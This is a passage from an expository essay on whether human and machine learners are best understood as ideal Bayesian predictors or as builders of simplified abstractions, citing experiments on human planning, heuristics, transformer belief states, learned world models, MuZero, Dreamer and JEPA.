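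People can simplify in ways other than leaving objects out. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people learned how flasks behaved and could choose how finely to observe them. They chose the medium level on 43% of decisions, the fine level on 38% and the coarse level on 19%. Those who used the medium level more also achieved more goals, though this may be because better learners preferred it. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) suggests that people simplify shapes as well. In its preliminary analyses, the shape that best explained people's judgments lay between an object's exact outline and the outline with all its hollows filled in.

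People can also simplify their plans. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied how 806 people divided routes through 30 networks into subgoals. They explain the divisions as a way to reduce the computation needed for planning without making the routes much worse. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* found that people used simpler strategies as the environment became more random. This makes sense because a detailed plan is less useful when chance is likely to disrupt it.

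### Can a Bayesian claim these results?

Ho's model still optimises, and it scores every plan by what would happen in the complete maze. Similarly, imagining many slightly different falls of a ball is sampling from a probability distribution, which is a standard way to approximate a Bayesian calculation. A defender of the ideal agent could therefore describe both models as ideal reasoning that also accounts for mental effort.

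That description is accurate, but it explains the results mostly by assuming that representing an obstacle takes effort. If it took no effort, the construal with two obstacles would be worth exactly as much as the one with all seven, and the model couldn't predict which ones people would forget. The mazes also involve almost no uncertainty for Bayes' rule to resolve, since everything is on the screen. In the falling-ball task, a defender of optimisation could count the effort of working out which bumpers matter. The mind would then be optimising its method of building a model, and the resulting model needn't be the best one.

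### When a simpler rule predicts better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues doubt that simplification has to reduce accuracy. They study "fast and frugal" heuristics, simple rules that need little information and suit the environments in which people use them. People can use one of these, take-the-best, to judge which of two cities is larger. They check clues, such as whether each city is a capital, from most to least reliable, and go by the first one that distinguishes the cities. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real-world data sets against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods, but on new cases take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

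Ignoring a real difference can make estimates more accurate. Suppose two coins land heads 50% and 60% of the time, and an observer sees ten tosses of each. Estimating each coin separately gives an average squared error of 0.0245. Treating the coins as identical and pooling all twenty tosses lowers the error to 0.0148, because chance affects the pooled estimate less. With a hundred tosses of each coin, separate estimates are more accurate, with an error of 0.0025 compared with 0.0037 for pooling.

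A Bayesian who expected the coins to be similar could do slightly better than pooling on ten tosses, by pulling the two estimates together without merging them. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2018 that heuristics like take-the-best correspond to Bayesian regression with extremely strong priors, and found that less extreme priors predicted best. So a crude rule can beat a fuller model that lacks a suitable prior, and takes much less work, but its success doesn't show that ignoring information is ideal.

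Lieder and Griffiths treat such heuristics as solutions to their formula. A computer search for good decision procedures under their assumptions turned up some known heuristics and a new one. A person using the new heuristic checks what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and accepts the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use it for the kinds of decision where, under those assumptions, they should.

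### Whether the mind is really Bayesian

A model can predict behaviour well without describing what happens in the brain. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has written that "the brain is literally Bayesian". Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, reply that the evidence doesn't justify this claim, and recommend staying agnostic. They think Bayesian models are popular partly because statistics and machine learning supply many ready-made tools for them.

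Colombo and colleagues describe five other mathematical ways to represent uncertainty, some of which fit results that are hard to explain with Bayesian models. In a well-known problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Someone who considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does, would prefer the first urn.

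Colombo and colleagues also make their case with Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another explanation of the evidence exists, in which case the Bayesian theory of the mind has a 20% chance of being true. If no other explanation exists, the theory must be true, so its prior probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. Suppose also that the theory implies the evidence, which would have an 80% chance of appearing if the theory were false. One successful fit then raises the theory's probability only to 33%. Ten independent successes would raise it to 78%, but Colombo and colleagues doubt that the successes are independent or that the theory really implies each of them. Researchers rarely know what priors their participants have, and can often adjust the assumed priors until the model fits.

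The argument doesn't show that Bayesian models are wrong, and Colombo and colleagues don't claim it does. Defenders can explain many of the anomalies with different priors or costs. The same caution applies to models of simplification. Ho's model and the just-in-time model describe very different processes but made nearly the same predictions about recall in mazes. Researchers could tell them apart only with scenes designed so that the two models' predictions differed.

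### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in Ho's and Chen's experiments could see everything relevant, nothing moved while they planned, and they were told what to aim for. Chen and colleagues also note that their tasks involve one moving object and only a few others that matter. People can easily look ahead when the scene is on a screen, but they have to rely on memory when planning tomorrow's journey. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Ho's approach to driving, and notes that earlier studies used simple grids to control the experiments tightly.

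The measures are also indirect. People may forget an obstacle that affected their plan, or remember one that didn't. Neither team asked people to plan different journeys through the same maze, which would have shown more directly how changing the goal changes what they represent. Ho's second experiment gave people much longer to plan, and their awareness still followed the model's predictions. But they had no reason to memorise irrelevant obstacles, so this is only weak evidence about what people do with spare time and memory.

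In all of these experiments, the researchers had already divided the world into obstacles, bumpers or levels of detail. Choosing two obstacles out of seven is much easier than learning to see a group of blue squares as an obstacle. Ho and colleagues suspect that the two abilities are closely connected, but their experiments tested only the ability to choose.

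## Experiments on what artificial learners model

A neural network that learns to predict a string of symbols has to develop its own way of dividing up the world. Researchers can record every number the network computes, so they can look for its summary of the past and check what that summary leaves out.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

If a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over, an observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. After seeing 0 1, the observer knows that the next bit is the random one. After seeing 1 0, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 1 is 50% in both cases, but the observer's beliefs differ about the bit after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

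*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol form such beliefs. In the main test, the source had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. A belief about the hidden state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer reaches after reading different strings form a fractal in that triangle. The transformer computed 64 numbers after each letter, and a single linear formula turned those numbers into points that reproduced the fractal. A formula fitted to 20% of the data worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which string, the same procedure did not reproduce the fractal.

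Another source produced two random bits and then a third that recorded whether they differed. An ideal observer of this source can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information about bits beyond the next one.

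This result is consistent with both foundations. The network's internal states follow Bayes' rule, but they also merge pasts that lead to the same future, as causal states do. An ideal agent would use the same summary for such simple sources. To distinguish the two views, we need a source for which storing the full belief takes a lot of memory.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from five hidden processes running side by side. The network receives a single symbol, one of 432, that encodes the outputs of all five. A joint belief about the processes needs 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 2 each, or 10 in total. When the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal states, and larger networks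 with room for the joint belief also used the smaller summary.

The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. A random symbol carries no information about any of the processes, and the observer can't tell which symbols are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked. Keeping separate beliefs now makes the predictions worse. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded to more dimensions and predicted better. With 20% random symbols, they ended up close to the small summary.

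This is good evidence that a network can learn a compact, slightly wrong model before the right one, even when it has enough capacity for the right one. The later expansion fits the view of abstraction as a shortcut, since longer training restored distinctions that the small summary had lost.

But more training doesn't always bring a network closer to the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the three-letter experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The errors in their beliefs and predictions fell smoothly. He then trained one network ten times longer than that. After roughly 30 million steps, its beliefs began to drift away from the Bayesian ones, and the error later started to level off. His explanation is that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so training may lead it towards a nearby set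 that it can represent, passing close to the ideal on the way. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single run.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the ideal also does not specify how a network will handle strings it never saw in training. Beliefs are harder to find in a network trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 groups of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B language model that may represent beliefs. It warns that features can form the right shape merely by covering neighbouring contexts.

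### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output of up to 256 symbols. The Bayes mixture over the programs has the lowest possible average log loss on such strings, so perfect training would produce that mixture. It is a limited version of Solomonoff's mixture because it excludes programs that run for too long.

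Exact Solomonoff predictions are uncomputable, so the researchers measured how close the networks came to the Bayesian ideal on simpler sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. For these sources, a method called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayes mixture. The largest transformer matched it, as did the largest LSTM, an older kind of network with a fixed-size memory of what it has seen. This test is a larger version of the one with two coins and the golden mean process.

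The results with random programs are less impressive. Transformers trained on them gained a little accuracy on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers failed on strings of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those they had trained on, both in the experiments with the simpler sources and in those with the 15 tasks. A Solomonoff predictor isn't limited by string length in this way. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal.

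They also changed the odds of drawing each program, which gave 137 times as many interesting ones, and proved that the resulting mixture is still universal under mild conditions. But someone has to decide what counts as interesting, and with finite training that choice affects what the network learns.

The theorems on approximate prediction allow a network to be close to the ideal on average but fail badly in rare environments. Li and Teng (2026) construct such a predictor in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. After one unlikely opening, it treats a long stretch of symbols as coin tosses. This hardly affects its average loss, but in a world that always starts with that opening, it learns nothing from symbols that might be perfectly predictable.

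Smaller changes do much less harm. Suppose the network's average loss is η bits above the ideal, and no environment becomes more than *C* times as common as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the total squared error, averaged over the new mix of environments, is then at most proportional to log₂ *C* + *C*η. With η at 0.01 and *C* at 8, the sum is 3.08, nearly all of it from the first term. Adding examples of rare but important tasks to the training data keeps *C* small for them.

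### A street map of Manhattan

A network can also predict well while its model of the world is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote journeys as lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

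The networks all did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their routes for new journeys were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

But legal moves are a weak test of a model. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations, and routes that reach different places should eventually allow different ones. A summary made of causal states would pass both tests.

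| Training data | Legal next turns | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with bad detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The true map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. When they replaced three in four, the network trained on random walks also did poorly, with only 51% of its routes valid. They used its routes to draw the map it seemed to be following, and found streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

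The network trained on shortest routes had few examples of a journey recovering from a wrong turn. Like a world model limited to an agent's usual behavior, it stopped working when the behavior changed. Training on random walks produced a better map because they covered more situations, even though they are useless as taxi routes.

A linear formula could recover the current intersection from the networks' internal states in at least 91% of cases, but the networks did not use this information consistently. Similarly, being able to recover the fractal beliefs from a network does not show that its predictions depend on them.

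Researchers have since used the taxi journeys to test new training methods, including the one in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer gave identical continuations for 65% of pairs of routes to the same place. A second transformer, which also had to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn, reached 71%, and its internal states took up about 53 dimensions instead of 160. The transformer with the more compact states also handled detours better. When random detours replaced three turns in four, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer.

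### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from elliptical orbits long before Isaac Newton explained those orbits by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions in new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

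They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and not on distance. When a learner started from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

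The network had a good model for the task it was trained on, which never required calculating a force. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had retained enough information about the board to predict the next legal moves.

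This fits the view that a learner's purpose determines what it keeps. But the abstraction is short-sighted, because two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later. The networks' design matters too. In a simpler test with an agent moving along a line of five positions, the researchers trained networks further on new labels for the positions and scored how consistently each network gave the same answer for different histories that ended at the same position. An LSTM scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer scored 0.48. A transformer can look back at any earlier symbol, which reduces the need to compress the past.

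*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes transformers' failure on orbits to their lack of simple assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that motion depends mainly on the recent past. Transformers with these assumptions built in learned a Newtonian model based on forces. Those given a longer history learned Kepler's ellipses instead. The tighter limit on history therefore led to the more general law, which is hard to explain if limits only make a model worse. But the researchers already knew which law they wanted when they chose the assumptions.

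### Consistency in the systems of 2026

The networks in the taxi and orbit experiments were small, and each learned from one kind of data, but Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models in 2024, using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues the same way.

Current systems are far more capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The researchers tested 18 recent models on easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. There are 136 families of four questions, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers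 kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked each of the four questions in a family four times and required all 16 answers to be correct. The same five models met this standard for 86% of the families on average, and the least consistent of all the models tested met it for about 19%.

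If mistakes were spread evenly at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. We would expect this from a system whose model of the world is good in most places and poor in a few. This evidence is indirect, though, because the benchmark scores answers and not how the models reach them.

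People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without tools, less than the best models scored on the full set. Nobody tested how consistent individual people were. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### How far separate networks agree

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, separately trained networks should represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola measured this similarity in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They took about a thousand captioned pictures and listed, for each picture, the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then made the same lists for the captions with a language model and counted how many entries the paired lists shared.

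More capable language models agreed more with vision networks. The highest scores were only about 0.16, so the two lists shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten, but this is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between these scores and full agreement is noise or a real difference.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Such agreement is weaker than sharing concepts. Two people might both place wolves next to dogs, one because the animals share ancestry and the other because they look alike.

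### Working versions of AIXI, and MuZero

We can also compare the two foundations by what systems built on them can do. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published Monte Carlo AIXI, the best-known working approximation of AIXI. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, and it plans by sampling possible futures instead of considering them all. It learned small games on its own, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it improved but stayed well short of perfect play. Its model has to predict every bit of what it observes, whether or not that bit affects the reward.

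Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng added abstraction to the approach in 2022. Their agent tries to control an epidemic in a large network of contacts. A network of 1,000 people, each in one of four possible conditions, has about 10⁶⁰² possible states. The agent has to summarise a network this large before it can apply exact Bayesian learning, so it describes the network by features written in formal logic, selects a useful subset, and applies the learning only to that subset.

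MuZero, which DeepMind published in its final form in 2020, uses its internal state to predict only rewards, the long-run value of a position and which moves are promising, not what the board or screen will look like. This approach is close to value equivalence in practice. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

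MuZero can do far more than Monte Carlo AIXI, but it also had deep neural networks and vastly more computation, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of abstraction. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is a better comparison. Like MuZero, it plans with a compressed internal state, but it trains that state to reconstruct the whole screen image. In 2023 a version of Dreamer became the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made series of easier tasks. Its designers removed different training signals and found that performance depended more on reconstructing the image than on predicting rewards and values.

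An agent may learn more by trying to model everything, even if it then plans with a summary. This makes sense when rewards are rare, because each image still gives the agent thousands of numbers to learn from. Learned models also have limits in planning. Huang and colleagues note that agents usually plan only a short way ahead with them and rely on estimated values for the rest. On long tasks, agents without any model have mostly done best.

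### Predicting summaries instead of raw data

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2022 that a network should learn by predicting its own internal description of the missing parts of an image or video, rather than their pixels. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network trained this way doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement of a robot arm, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

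Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, worked out how much data this approach can save. They used an artificial grammar with *L* hidden levels and *v* symbols at each level. Each symbol can expand in *m* ways into a group of symbols on the level below, and the bottom level is the visible string. If the symbol *a* can become 000 or 101, these two groups are synonyms. A learner can discover this because both appear in the same contexts. But the evidence weakens with distance in the hierarchy, because the learner needs *m* times as many examples for each unresolved choice between synonyms.

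A network that predicts visible symbols needs roughly *vm*^(*L*+1) examples to recover the hidden levels below the top one. A network that predicts its own internal description needs roughly *vm*³, however many levels there are, because once it has learned one level, it can treat that level's symbols as its new data, and the next level is no harder to learn. With *v* = 16 symbols, *m* = 8 expansions and *L* = 4 levels, the first network needs about 524,000 examples and the second about 8,200. With eight levels, the first needs about 2.1 billion, while the second needs the same number as before.

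Korchinski and colleagues proved the second result for a clustering algorithm, under some assumptions about the grammar. They also tested data2vec, an existing method that predicts its own representations. The number of examples it needed grew roughly as *m*^2.8, close to the predicted *m*^3. Transformers of the same size that predicted hidden symbols followed the formula that requires more examples.

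The grammar is much tidier than any real language, because every sentence has the same structure and no group of symbols is ambiguous. Korchinski and colleagues also expect both kinds of training to produce the same internal representations given plenty of data. If they are right, predicting summaries leads to the same model sooner, as we would expect if abstraction is a shortcut. With only 10,000 examples of the eight-level grammar, however, the kind of training determines whether the learner finds the deeper structure at all.

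The gains on real text are small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training the models to predict internal states as well raised average accuracy on eight standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but worsened log loss by about 0.05 bits per token. The gain was much larger on a puzzle that requires planning, in which the network has to combine several numbers to reach a target. The ordinary transformer solved 33% of the puzzles, and one that also predicted its next internal state solved 55%.

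### Language models that predict every token

Large language models are first trained to predict every token of an enormous amount of text. Log loss counts a bit of surprise about a comma the same as a bit of surprise about a murderer's name, and the network isn't given any labels for which distinctions matter. Solomonoff induction is the ideal solution to this prediction task, and training networks on the task has produced the most general AI systems so far. The networks learn useful abstractions even though abstraction isn't an explicit goal of the training, which is the strongest practical evidence for starting from the ideal agent.

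But the training objective doesn't determine which abstractions a limited network will learn. Networks trained on taxi routes, orbits and Othello made nearly perfect predictions, yet their models differed from the truth in ways that no theory of the ideal predictor would have led us to expect. To explain which abstractions these networks learned, researchers had to consider the training data, the design of the network and how much past input it could use.

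The amount of data is also a problem for the ideal as an account of human learning. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, over 100,000 times more than a child encounters before becoming competent. Children may need less because they predict at a more abstract level, but they also have other senses, can act on the world, and are born with brains that evolution has shaped.

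Text is unusually favourable data for a learner that tries to predict everything. People discard most of what they saw and heard before they write a sentence, so a network that predicts the sentence is predicting someone's summary. Raw images and video are not filtered this way. In the epiplexity experiments, almost all the information in images was unpredictable detail, and the leading models of 2026 still make most of their elementary mistakes with pictures. Training on raw video without any text would be a harder test of the idea that predicting everything is enough, because the network would have to learn which details to ignore.
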